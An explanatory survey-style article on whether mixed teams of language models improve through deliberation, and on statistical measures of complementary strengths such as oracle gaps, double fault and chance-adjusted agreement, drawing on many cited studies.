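# Do stronger language models improve weaker teammates? Mixed-model deliberation and the measurement of complementary strengths

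## How several language models deliberate and what counts as improvement

In multi-agent debate, several language models, or several copies of one, answer the same question. Each participant, called an agent, consists of a language model, its instructions, and the conversation it has seen so far. The agents first answer separately, then read each other's answers and reasons and answer again, for one or more rounds. A majority vote usually decides the final answer. A mixed team is one whose agents run on at least two different models.

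The name "debate" is a little misleading because in most of these experiments no agent has to defend a side. "Deliberation" describes the exchange better. "Debate" also has an older meaning in AI safety, where two systems argue before a judge, often a human, who must decide between them.

Mixed teams seem promising because different companies train their models on different data. The models may therefore fail on different questions, and a model that has the right answer may correct the others. Some products already combine models in simpler ways. According to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, a Claude model can review a report that a GPT model drafted, or both can write full reports for the user to compare. Whether a mixed team counts as an improvement depends a good deal on what one compares it with. A weak model may gain a lot from a strong one while the team as a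 whole does worse than the strong model would alone.

### The standard procedure

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) set out the procedure that most later experiments follow. At round 0, each agent receives only the question and writes a solution with its reasoning. The program running the experiment then copies the other agents' responses into each agent's next prompt, with a request to use them as additional advice and give an updated answer. All the agents revise simultaneously, so each works from the others' responses in the previous round. This step can be repeated, though on arithmetic problems Du and colleagues found no further gain beyond four rounds. They call the opening answers "Round 1", while others count from zero, so "two rounds" can mean one exchange or two.

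Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, write the same procedure as a formula. Let $q$ be the question, $l_i$ the model behind agent $i$, and $g_i^t$ the response of that agent at round $t$. Leaving out the fixed wording of the prompts,

$$g_i^0 \sim l_i(q), \qquad g_i^t \sim l_i\big(q,\; g_i^{t-1},\; \{g_j^{t-1}\}_{j \neq i}\big).$$

The sign $\sim$ means that the model samples its response randomly, so even identical copies can disagree. After the last round, a program extracts the final answer from each response, and the answer most agents give becomes the team's.

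Much of what happens in a mixed team follows from the fact that nothing in the formula identifies the best model. Every agent has one vote and an equal place in the others' prompts. An agent that reads two conflicting solutions can judge them only by their content, unless the experimenter adds a hint about which agents are reliable.

Researchers vary which agents see each other's answers, how the discussion runs and how the prompts are worded. *Debate or Vote* (2025) represents the possible arrangements as a graph in which an edge joins any two agents that see each other's answers; in the standard procedure, every pair is joined. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave teams of four agents four rounds of open discussion, in random speaking order, before the vote. Du and colleagues found that prompts encouraging each agent to keep its own solution led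 to longer debates and better final answers. Without such prompts, the models were rather "agreeable", which the researchers tentatively attributed to training on human feedback. Debates usually ended in agreement, sometimes on a wrong answer that the agents confidently affirmed.

### One question in a three-model team

One problem in Du and colleagues' paper is to find the total number of gems in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. There are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, so the total is 595.

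Suppose a team of one strong model and two weaker ones is given this problem. The strong model answers 595. Both weaker models mistakenly double the diamonds instead of the rubies, count 350 emeralds, and answer 665. A vote at round 0 would return 665, by two to one.

The agents then read one another's messages. Each agent is both a receiver, whose answer may change, and a peer, whose message another agent reads. A weaker model sees one solution that ends in 595 and another that agrees with its own. If it checks both against the text of the problem, it can find the line about emeralds where they differ and correct its answer. A single correction gives 595 a two-to-one majority, provided that the strong model has kept its answer.

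The strong model may not have kept its correct answer, 595, after reading two solutions that both gave 665. If it switches to 665 and the weaker models don't change their answers, all three are wrong, and if the next prompt contains only the previous round's responses, the correct answer no longer appears in the discussion. Because the models revise simultaneously, the strong model could also switch to 665 just as one weaker model switches to 595. The vote would still be 665, even though one weaker model had improved.

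Real exchanges can be messier. In the transcript that Du and colleagues print for the treasure chest problem, one of two agents begins with 225. After reading the correct solution, it accepts the number of rubies but still gets the number of emeralds wrong, and arrives at 560. It reaches the correct answer, 595, only after another exchange. They also print a problem about a file download on which ChatGPT and Google's Bard both start out wrong, with 120 and 100 minutes, and ChatGPT then works out the correct answer of 160. Cases like this are the best argument for letting models talk, because no method of choosing between the opening answers could have produced the correct one.

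### Voting and routing, the cheaper alternatives

A single model can also hold a vote with itself. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, prompt a model to reason step by step, sample many separate solutions to the same question, ignore the reasoning and count the final answers. The most frequent answer wins:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{k=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_k = a),$$

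where $a_k$ is the final answer of the $k$-th sample out of $m$. With 40 samples per question, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

The method works because different valid lines of reasoning reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers. Suppose a model solves a problem in 40 of every 100 attempts, and no single wrong answer turns up more than 10 times. A vote over many samples will then almost always be right. But if 50 of the attempts misread the problem in the same way, more samples make the wrong answer more likely to win. Wang and colleagues call the procedure a "self-ensemble" because it uses one model where an ordinary ensemble combines several. Votes can also be counted across different models, as at round 0 in the treasure-chest example. Voting requires answers that a program can match,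 such as a number or the letter of an option.

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines routing as assigning each query to the most suitable model in a pool. A router may compare a new question with earlier ones for which each model's performance is known, or it may predict the quality of each model's answer and weigh that against the price. *RouteJudge* (2026) also describes cascades, which send the question to a cheap model first and call a stronger one only when the reply looks doubtful. Routing is in everyday use. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that picks between them.

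A router chooses which model's answer to use, usually before any model has answered. If it always chose correctly, it would reach oracle accuracy, the share of questions that at least one model in the pool gets right. Voting doesn't require this choice, but it can give the wrong answer when most of the models make the same error. In deliberation, the models evaluate one another's reasons and can then change their answers. Three agents that answer at round 0 and revise twice produce nine answers, while routing typically requires only one.

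### Three meanings of improvement

A study may find that "debate improves accuracy" and mean any of several things by it.

Improvement may mean that the weaker model's accuracy after reading a peer's response exceeds its accuracy at round 0. Part of this gain may not come from the peer, because a model that answers a second time sometimes corrects itself anyway. To account for this, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, also run a team of three copies of the weaker model. They subtract the change in accuracy in that team from the change in the mixed team. The difference is the gain from having a different model on the team.

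The claim may instead be about the whole team, compared with its best member, the model with the highest accuracy on the task. Pappu and colleagues take two terms for this comparison from organizational psychology. A team shows weak synergy if it outperforms the average of its members, and strong synergy if it matches or exceeds the best of them. The gap between these two standards is large when the members' accuracies differ widely. If one model scores 90% and two others score 60%, the average is 70%, so a team that scores 75% shows weak synergy but scores 15 points below the best model alone.

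Or the claim may be that discussion does something that repetition alone would not. This can be tested against an equal-cost vote, which is a majority vote over as many independent answers as the deliberation would have generated. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) compare three agents deliberating over three rounds, including round 0, with nine independent answers. For a mixed team, the nine answers come from the same models in the same proportions. Only the number of answers is equal. Deliberating agents also read one another's text, and Ferreira and colleagues found that, as a result, deliberation used 3.4 times as many tokens in total as the vote (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and that providers charge for).

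Take an imaginary team of one strong model and two equally weak ones, which together write nine answers to each question:

| Question | Point of comparison | After deliberation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the weaker model become more accurate? | 60% (the same model at round 0) | 72% | Yes |
| Does the team beat its best member? | 85% (the strong model alone) | 80% (the team's vote) | No |
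| Does the team beat an equal-cost vote? | 82% (nine independent answers) | 80% (the team's vote) | No |

All three rows can be true of one experiment. A researcher studying how models influence each other would rightly report a gain of 12 points, but someone who wants correct answers and has access to the strong model should ask that model instead of generating the other eight answers.

A fourth common comparison is between the team's vote after discussion and the same agents' vote at round 0. It makes deliberation look better than either of the team comparisons in the table does. Wynn and colleagues report it alongside each model's own score. When one GPT-4o-mini deliberated with two copies of the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on a general-knowledge test, the team's accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.0%, but GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%. Discussion recovered a little of the accuracy the team had lost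 by letting two weaker models outvote the stronger one.

Success in one comparison does not guarantee success in another. If two weak models regularly outvote a strong one, the equal-cost vote over all three performs poorly, and a team can easily beat it while still doing worse than the strong model. A team may also beat one answer from its best member but lose to a vote over nine answers from that member. Nilayam and colleagues argue that a system may justify several times the cost of one model if it creates a new collective ability, but a system that passes on one capable member's answer has to compete with calling that member directly.

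The founding experiments left open whether debate beats voting with equal computation and whether a mixed team reliably beats its best member. On 100 school mathematics problems, Du and colleagues measured 77% accuracy for a single ChatGPT agent, 81% for a majority vote and 85% for debate, each with an uncertainty of about four points. The debating agents wrote more answers than the voting agents, so the two methods did not use equal computation. In a small trial with a mixed team, Bard solved 11 of 20 problems, ChatGPT solved 14, and the two together solved 17. The team's three-problem lead over ChatGPT is too small to support much of a conclusion.

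### The tests and the models that take them

The same few tests recur throughout this literature, mainly because a program can mark them.

GSM8K, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) describes MATH as 12,500 high-school competition problems across seven subjects and five difficulty levels. Many studies use a 500-problem subset, MATH-500. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions in 57 fields, from elementary mathematics to law. Its successor, *MMLU-Pro* (2024), raises the number of options from four to ten and has more questions that require reasoning. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) counts over 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro. GPQA has 448 questions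 in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that specialists scored 65% on GPQA and skilled non-specialists with web access scored 34%. The hardest 198 questions form GPQA Diamond. CommonsenseQA, by Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), has 12,247 multiple-choice questions that draw on everyday knowledge.

Many of the controlled studies use small or older models. *M3MAD-Bench* (Ao Li, Jinghui Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). Wynn and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. One reason for using such models is cost. Another, according to Ferreira and colleagues, is that debate has "nothing to improve" on a test that a leading model has nearly mastered, so its effect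 is measurable only where models still fail.

Even small models score so high on GSM8K that a peer can add little. Nilayam and colleagues measured 91.9% for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, so even a flawless peer could add at most 8.1 points. They ran most of their comparisons on the harder MATH problems, where the same model scored 58.7% and a peer could add far more. Pappu and colleagues included stronger models, among them GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and harder tests, but the expense limited them to 100 questions per test. Results from models with 7 billion parameters may not carry over to much stronger ones, which may be better both at following a correct argument and at making a wrong one look sound.

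## Measuring whether two models have complementary strengths

Two models that both score 80% on a test may fail on the same fifth of the questions or on different fifths. They can correct each other only if their failures differ, which average scores cannot show. Researchers therefore compare models question by question, using several measures of how much their failures overlap. Most of these measures also depend on the models' accuracy, which makes them easy to misread.

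### Capability profiles

A capability profile lists a model's accuracy by subject or by benchmark. Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025), in *The ORCA Benchmark*, put 500 practical calculation problems to five chatbots, on matters such as savings, body mass index and lottery odds. These are the results for four of the chatbots in four of the seven subject areas:

| Subject (questions) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4 | ChatGPT-5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
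|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry (57) | 50.9% | 61.4% | 40.4% | 10.5% |
| Health and sports (67) | 46.3% | 55.2% | 44.8% | 47.8% |
| Math and conversions (147) | 83.0% | 76.9% | 66.7% | 74.1% |
| Statistics and probability (31) | 80.6% | 71.0% | 61.3% | 64.5% |
| All seven subjects (500) | 63.0% | 62.8% | 49.4% | 52.0% |

Gemini and Grok differ by a single question overall, but Grok leads by ten points in biology and chemistry, and Gemini leads by almost as much in statistics, though that lead comes from only three questions. DeepSeek scores slightly higher than ChatGPT-5 on the whole test but only about a quarter as high in biology and chemistry. Sending each question to whichever of Gemini and Grok did better in its subject would give 328 correct answers, against 315 for Gemini alone. That probably overstates the gain slightly, because the same questions are used to choose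 the model and to score it.

Profiles can also miss complementarity. Gemini beats ChatGPT-5 in all seven subjects, so the profiles give no reason to consult ChatGPT-5. But Herambourg and colleagues also measured a correlation of only 0.38 between the two models' patterns of right and wrong answers. Together with the two accuracies, this implies that ChatGPT-5 was right on about 45 of the 185 questions that Gemini got wrong.

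Models' strengths may differ by question difficulty as well as by subject. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes two models that both score 83.3% on the same test but succeed on questions of different difficulty. It compares them using item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. The two models receive different ability estimates because a correct answer to a hard question is stronger evidence of ability than a correct answer to an easy one.

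### The two-by-two table

For any two models, A and B, every question falls into one of four cells. The letter in each cell stands for the number of questions in it, and $N$ is the total.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | $a$ | $b$ |
| **A wrong** | $c$ | $d$ |

All the common pairwise measures come from these four numbers:

- Disagreement is the share of questions that exactly one model gets right, $(b+c)/N$.
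- Double fault, or co-failure, is the share that both get wrong, $d/N$.
- The joint-correctness complement is the share that the two models do not both get right, $(b+c+d)/N$.
- Jaccard error overlap is the number of questions both get wrong, divided by the number that at least one gets wrong, $d/(b+c+d)$.
- Oracle accuracy is $(a+b+c)/N$, which for two models is one minus the double fault. The oracle gap is its lead over the better model's accuracy.

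Suppose model A answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 60. The table below shows two ways this could happen. In the complementary pair, B is right on ten questions that A gets wrong. In the nested pair, B is right only where A is also right.

| | Complementary pair | Nested pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 60 |
| Only A right | 30 | 20 |
| Only B right | 10 | 0 |
| Neither right | 10 | 20 |
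| Disagreement | 40% | 20% |
| Double fault | 10% | 20% |
| Joint-correctness complement | 50% | 40% |
| Jaccard error overlap | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Oracle accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Oracle gap | 10 points | 0 points |

The stronger model's accuracy is 80% in both pairs, and the oracle gap is the share of questions that only B gets right. A perfect router could gain ten percentage points over the stronger model with the complementary pair but nothing with the nested pair.

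In the nested pair, model B could still learn the answers to 20 questions from A. The weaker model's possible improvement depends on $b$, while the team's possible advantage over its best member depends on $c$. Disagreement adds $b$ and $c$ together, so it doesn't distinguish between them. If A were right on 80 questions and B on 40 of those same 80, the two would disagree on 40% of the questions, as the complementary pair does, but the oracle gap would be zero.

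### Why diversity scores partly restate accuracy

The mean accuracy of two models is $(2a+b+c)/2N$. Subtracting this from one gives

$$1-\text{mean accuracy}=\frac{b+c+2d}{2N}=\text{double fault}+\tfrac12\,\text{disagreement}.$$

Both pairs in the example have a mean accuracy of 70%. The remaining 30% is the double-fault rate plus half the disagreement rate, which is 10 + 20 for the complementary pair and 20 + 10 for the nested one. Once the mean accuracy is known, double fault and disagreement therefore determine each other. The joint-correctness complement is the sum of the two full rates, so it adds no further information.

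All three measures change with the mean accuracy of the pair. Two models that each score 95% can disagree on at most 10% of questions, while two that each score 60% can disagree on up to 80%. Picking the pair with the most disagreement therefore tends to favor weak models.

Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested how much this matters in practice. Kim took 30 models' answers to 356 MMLU-Pro questions and formed every possible team of two, three or four models, 31,900 in all. Kim then compared each team's majority vote with its best member and tested which diversity measures predicted the difference.

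All 31,900 teams had an oracle gap, though lucky answers can contribute to such gaps. But the vote beat the best member in only 9.98% of the three-model teams. That figure rises to 18.71% when the best member is chosen on one half of the questions and tested on the other, because a model that looks best on one set of questions has usually been a little lucky on that set. Kim's rule requires more than half of the members to be right, so a two-model team can never beat its best member, and a four-model team gets no credit when exactly two members are right.

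The scarcity of wins is less surprising given that, in a team of three, the vote gains a question only when the best member is wrong and both others are right. It loses a question when only the best member is right. A single dissenting model with the right answer adds to the oracle gap but does not help the vote.

Measures of a team's diversity largely reflect how accurate its members are. The accuracies of the best and the average member accounted for 98.9% of the variation in the joint-correctness complement, 92.2% in disagreement, 85.7% in double fault and 56.4% in Jaccard overlap. This is why diversity appears to harm teams in the raw data. Among three-model teams, disagreement had a correlation of −0.667 with the vote's advantage over the best member, and teams with greater Jaccard overlap had better results. Most teams with much disagreement had weak members, whose votes worsened the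 result.

Donghwan Kim then removed the part of each measure and of the vote's advantage that these two accuracies could predict. The correlation for disagreement changed from negative to +0.292. Only double fault kept its direction under every method of adjustment. Teams whose members failed together more often did worse, with a correlation of −0.432. Repeating the analysis on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, gave −0.553.

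This remaining signal is modest, and on hard questions it shrank to around −0.2. When Kim used it to predict which unseen teams would beat their best member, it ranked a winning team above a losing one 59.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The audit also covers only questions for which a program could read all 30 models' answers, and these were easier than the rest.

### Teams of three or more

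For a larger team, oracle accuracy is one minus the share of questions that every member gets wrong. Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that pairwise measures cannot determine this share for teams of three or more.

Pairwise tables of right and wrong answers don't determine the oracle accuracy or majority-vote accuracy of three models. Suppose each model gets 50 of 100 questions right, and any two are wrong together on 25. In one case, all three are right on 25 questions, and exactly two are wrong on each of the other 75. At least one model is always right, so oracle accuracy is 100%, but a majority vote is right on only 25 questions. In another case with the same pairwise tables, all three are wrong on 25 questions, and exactly one is wrong on each of the other 75. Oracle accuracy and majority-vote accuracy are then both 75%.

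Chen measured the all-wrong share directly. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500. The best model scored 83.6% and the oracle 94.8%, a gap of 11.2 points. On GPQA Diamond, at least one of 52 models answered each of 130 multiple-choice questions correctly, so the oracle scored 100%, 15.4 points above the best model.

Some of that perfect score comes from the multiple-choice format. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would almost certainly be right. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the GPQA questions and asked for free answers, every model failed on ten of them, although each of the 79 had been answered correctly by at least one model when the options were present. An oracle gap on a multiple-choice test therefore overstates how often some member of a large team knows the answer.

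Marking errors can distort the gap too. Chen's first marking program took the first letter it found as the model's choice, so it misjudged models that gave long answers, in one case by 26 percentage points. Such errors can make two models look complementary when they only format their answers differently.

Oracle accuracy caps the accuracy of voting and routing but not of deliberation, which can produce a right answer that no member gave at round 0, as in Du and colleagues' file-download problem. No measure of the round 0 answers can show how often this happens.

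### Agreement beyond chance

Two accurate models often agree just because both are usually right. Testing whether they are unusually alike therefore requires subtracting the agreement expected from their accuracies alone.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, begin with a measure called error consistency, which comes from research on image recognition. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong. If their successes were independent, the expected share would be

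$$c_{\text{exp}}=\text{acc}_1\,\text{acc}_2+(1-\text{acc}_1)(1-\text{acc}_2).$$

Error consistency is the excess over this expectation, as a fraction of the largest excess possible:

$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

For accuracies of 80% and 60%, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56. The complementary pair has $c_{\text{obs}}=0.60$, so $k$ is 0.04/0.44, or about 0.09. The nested pair has $c_{\text{obs}}=0.80$ and $k$ of about 0.55. Independent models with these accuracies would both miss only eight questions, and even the complementary pair shares slightly more errors than that.

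Many studies report the ordinary correlation between two models' errors, which behaves similarly. This correlation is 0.10 for the complementary pair and 0.61 for the nested one. No pair with accuracies of 80% and 60% can have a correlation above 0.61, because A fails on fewer questions than B and so cannot share all of B's failures. A moderate correlation between a strong and a weak model may therefore mean that the weak one solves none of the questions the strong one misses.

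Neither error consistency nor the correlation distinguishes two models that give the same wrong answer from two that give different wrong answers. The distinction matters for a team, since a shared wrong answer can win a vote and different wrong answers at least reveal a disagreement. Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), takes it into account. It also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option. If $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to option $o$, the observed agreement on a question is the chance that they would pick the same option:

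$$\sum_o p_1(o)\,p_2(o).$$

Averaging this over all questions gives $c^{p}_{\text{obs}}$. For the chance level, let $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The calculation spreads whatever remains evenly over the wrong options. With $n$ options per question,

$$c^{p}_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+\frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{n-1},\qquad \kappa_p=\frac{c^{p}_{\text{obs}}-c^{p}_{\text{exp}}}{1-c^{p}_{\text{exp}}}.$$

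A value of zero means the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would, and a negative value means they agree less often. Suppose the nested pair answers questions with four options, and each model puts all its probability on one answer. Then $\kappa_p$ is 0.59 if the models choose the same wrong option on all 20 questions that both get wrong, and 0.19 if they always choose different wrong options. Error consistency is 0.55 in both cases.

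A simpler approach is to count how often two models give the same answer on questions they both get wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applies this measure to two leaderboards. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and three wrong options per question, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, they matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choice. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, matched on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the two models have no publicly stated relationship.

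This number is the percentage of two models' shared failures on which they match, so it doesn't measure how often they fail together. If the complementary pair matched on 6 of its 10 shared failures and the nested pair on 12 of its 20, both would score 60%.

The baseline is also questionable because it assumes that all wrong options are equally attractive, although test writers design some of them to tempt people. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a stricter comparison between GPT-4.1 and Claude on 46 GPQA questions, using a chance level that preserves each model's preferences among the option letters. With only 12 items that both models got wrong, one of the comparisons was not statistically significant.

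### Whether stronger models err more alike

If better models make increasingly similar mistakes, mixed teams will have less to offer as models improve. Both 2025 papers found this trend toward similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro and a collection of hard reasoning tasks.

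Kim and colleagues found that two models' errors were more alike when the models shared a developer or an architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after controlling for these factors. In their regression for Helm, the predicted rate of matching wrong answers is about 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate.

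The main challenge to these findings is that two models that succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will often fail together, even if they have nothing else in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalyzed the two leaderboards using item response theory, so that the chance level accounted for each question's difficulty. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote *Correlated Errors*.

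That is not conclusive, because question difficulty is itself estimated from the models' answers. When Jo and colleagues fitted their method to OpenAI's models alone, those models appeared unrelated to one another, because the method treated questions they all failed as very hard. The correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared as Jo and colleagues added models from other companies. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible chance model can explain away any pattern of shared errors. On the Hugging Face data, models still fell into two clusters that seemed to follow their developers and families, which Jo and colleagues take as evidence of some real similarity.

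The dispute matters less to someone building a team. If every member fails on a question, no member can correct the others, whether they fail because of similar training or because the question is hard. Chance-corrected measures help explain why models fail together and predict whether they will do so on new material, but the possible gain on a given test depends on the uncorrected counts.

Newer tests cover much stronger models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) used models as judges that choose the better of two responses. On 400 pairs of responses, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average accuracy of 92% and an average error correlation of 0.56. Five small open-weight models had an average accuracy of 66% and an average error correlation of 0.20. On 300 pairs about safety, the stronger models were only slightly more accurate than the small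 ones (71% versus 65%), but their errors were still much more correlated (0.60 versus 0.29). Accuracy alone therefore probably doesn't explain the difference in correlation. The cause is unknown, though Hossain and colleagues found that training small judges further with reinforcement learning slightly lowered their correlation.

They also adjusted for difficulty, which barely changed the correlation among the leading models on the 400 pairs, from 0.465 to 0.467. But they estimated difficulty from the open-weight judges, whose errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. Adjusting for what small models find hard could hardly have changed the result, so it doesn't answer the objection that Jo and colleagues raise.

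Despite the correlation of only 0.07, a small judge may be little help to a large one. A rough calculation from the average accuracies implies that an open-weight judge was right on about 57% of the cases that a leading model got wrong, while random guessing between the two options would be right on 50%. The voting results are consistent with this. On the 400 pairs, a vote of eleven large and small judges got seven fewer pairs right than a vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On the safety pairs, where the accuracies were closer, the mixed vote got ten more right. Neither difference is large enough to support a firm conclusion.

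Results on other tasks are mixed. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) compared twelve models on commonsense questions with a misleading cue. The five pairs with the greatest Jaccard overlap in their failures all came from a cluster of weaker open-weight models, and the five with the least all included Claude Opus 4.7. Jaccard overlap falls when one model fails much less often than the other, so this result may not contradict the trend. For example, if a model fails on five questions and its partner fails on those five and 45 more, the overlap is only 0.10, even though the partner can't correct any of the model's failures.

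In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Some correlation is unavoidable, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) illustrates how shared errors can limit what a team gains. Three models from different companies read the same news sources and decided how 1,189 prediction-market questions had turned out. Their error correlations ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. The best voting method, which gave more weight to confident answers, reached 83.43% accuracy, one percentage point above the best single model.

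Lower similarity seems to help when one model is trained on another's answers. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on the answers of weaker ones, across 15 tasks and 12 pairs of models. The stronger model improved more when the two were less similar, even after allowing for the difference in accuracy. Some of the gain came on questions that the weaker model got right but the stronger model got wrong even after training on the correct answers. The stronger model reached 42.2% accuracy on these questions after training on the weaker model's answers. A weaker model can evidently pass on knowledge that a stronger one lacks, though changing a model's parameters differs from showing it a message.

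### Predicting shared failures from ordinary text

All the measures so far require test questions with known answers. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) ask whether models' ordinary writing can reveal which models will fail together. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts and used a compression program to compare the texts.

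Compression programs save space by exploiting repeated patterns. If two texts share many patterns, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one of them. Let $L_{\text{joined}}$ be the compressed length of the two texts joined together, and let $L_{\text{small}}$ and $L_{\text{large}}$ be the smaller and the larger of their separate compressed lengths. The normalized compression distance is

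$$\text{NCD}=\frac{L_{\text{joined}}-L_{\text{small}}}{L_{\text{large}}}.$$

It is close to zero for texts that share nearly all their patterns and close to one for texts that share almost none.

The program can also assign two texts a small distance just because they use the same characters in similar proportions. To remove this effect, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every response 20 times, which keeps the proportions but destroys the order, and measured the distances again. They then subtracted from each original distance the part predictable from the shuffled distances. The remainder reflects the order of the text, and they interpret it as a sign of how differently two models produce their output.

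Next they tested the models on ten benchmarks, with five attempts at each question. Among comparisons in which at least one of two models was wrong, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. Their chance level also accounts for how often the other 36 models gave each wrong answer, so it does not assume that all wrong answers are equally likely.

Pairs of models whose writing differed more failed together less often. After adjustment for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the average correlation between difference in writing and shared failure was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), and the correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks. Excess shared failure was 0.167 in the group of pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 in the group with the most different writing, a 48% reduction. When pairs were grouped by similarity of meaning instead, the figures were nearly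 equal, at 0.141 and 0.139. The result also depended on the shuffling step, without which greater difference in writing was associated with slightly more shared failure.

A correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5% of the variation that remains after the adjustments, so the method is far too weak to predict how any given pair will behave. It could help narrow a long list of candidate models when no marked test exists. Tieman and Markou did not test whether teams of models that write differently perform better.

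## Whether measured complementarity is real and can guide the choice of a team

Researchers compute an oracle gap from answers they have already graded. But language models answer partly at random, so some correct answers are lucky, and the same model might get the same question wrong on its next attempt. So even models with no lasting differences can show a large gap.

### How luck inflates the oracle gap

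Suppose two identical models each have a 50% chance of solving any question on a test, and each answers once. Each model scores about 50%. The two models fail together on about 25% of the questions, so the oracle scores about 75%, 25 points more than either model. A second run would give a gap of about the same size, but it would come from different questions.

Repeated attempts reduce the problem but don't remove it. If five identical models each try a question 16 times, with a 20% chance of success on each attempt, they will average 3.2 successes. But the highest-scoring model will typically have about 5, a measured success rate of over 30%. The largest of several noisy estimates tends to be an overestimate, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

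The best single model's score is also the largest of several noisy numbers, so it tends to be too high. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) proves that choosing the best model on the same questions therefore makes the measured gap between it and the oracle too small on average. This error partly offsets the inflation of the oracle's score but is usually smaller, because a model's overall score averages over hundreds of questions, while its success rate on one question may rest on a single answer. *The Capability Frontier* (2026), which covers 21 models and 16 benchmarks, corrects the oracle's score for inflation by lucky results. Its simulations also show that the oracle's lead grows as a test mixes more topics, so the gap depends on the choice of questions as well as on the models.

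Shihab and colleagues separate what an oracle gains from what any router could gain. Let $R_m$ be 1 if model $m$ answers a question correctly and 0 otherwise, and let $Z$ be whatever the router knows before any model answers, such as the text of the question. The accuracies of the oracle and of the best possible router are

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_m R_m\Big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_m \Pr(R_m=1\mid Z)\Big].$$

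The oracle's choice is based on which models actually succeed, while the router's is based only on their chances of success given $Z$. For the two identical models, the oracle's value is 0.75 and the router's is 0.50, and no router can close any of that 25-point gap. The router's value can never exceed the oracle's, and the two are equal only if $Z$ always identifies a successful model when there is one.

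### Reshuffling stored answers

In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) tested how large a gap luck alone would produce. They trained one vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, five times on the same 400 geometry problems. They changed only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Each of the five resulting models answered each of 240 new problems 16 times.

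A model counted as covering a problem if its success rate on it reached a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.10, two correct answers out of 16 are enough. The oracle covers a problem if any of the five models does. At this threshold, it covered 27 more of the 240 problems than the best single model, a gap of 0.113 in coverage.

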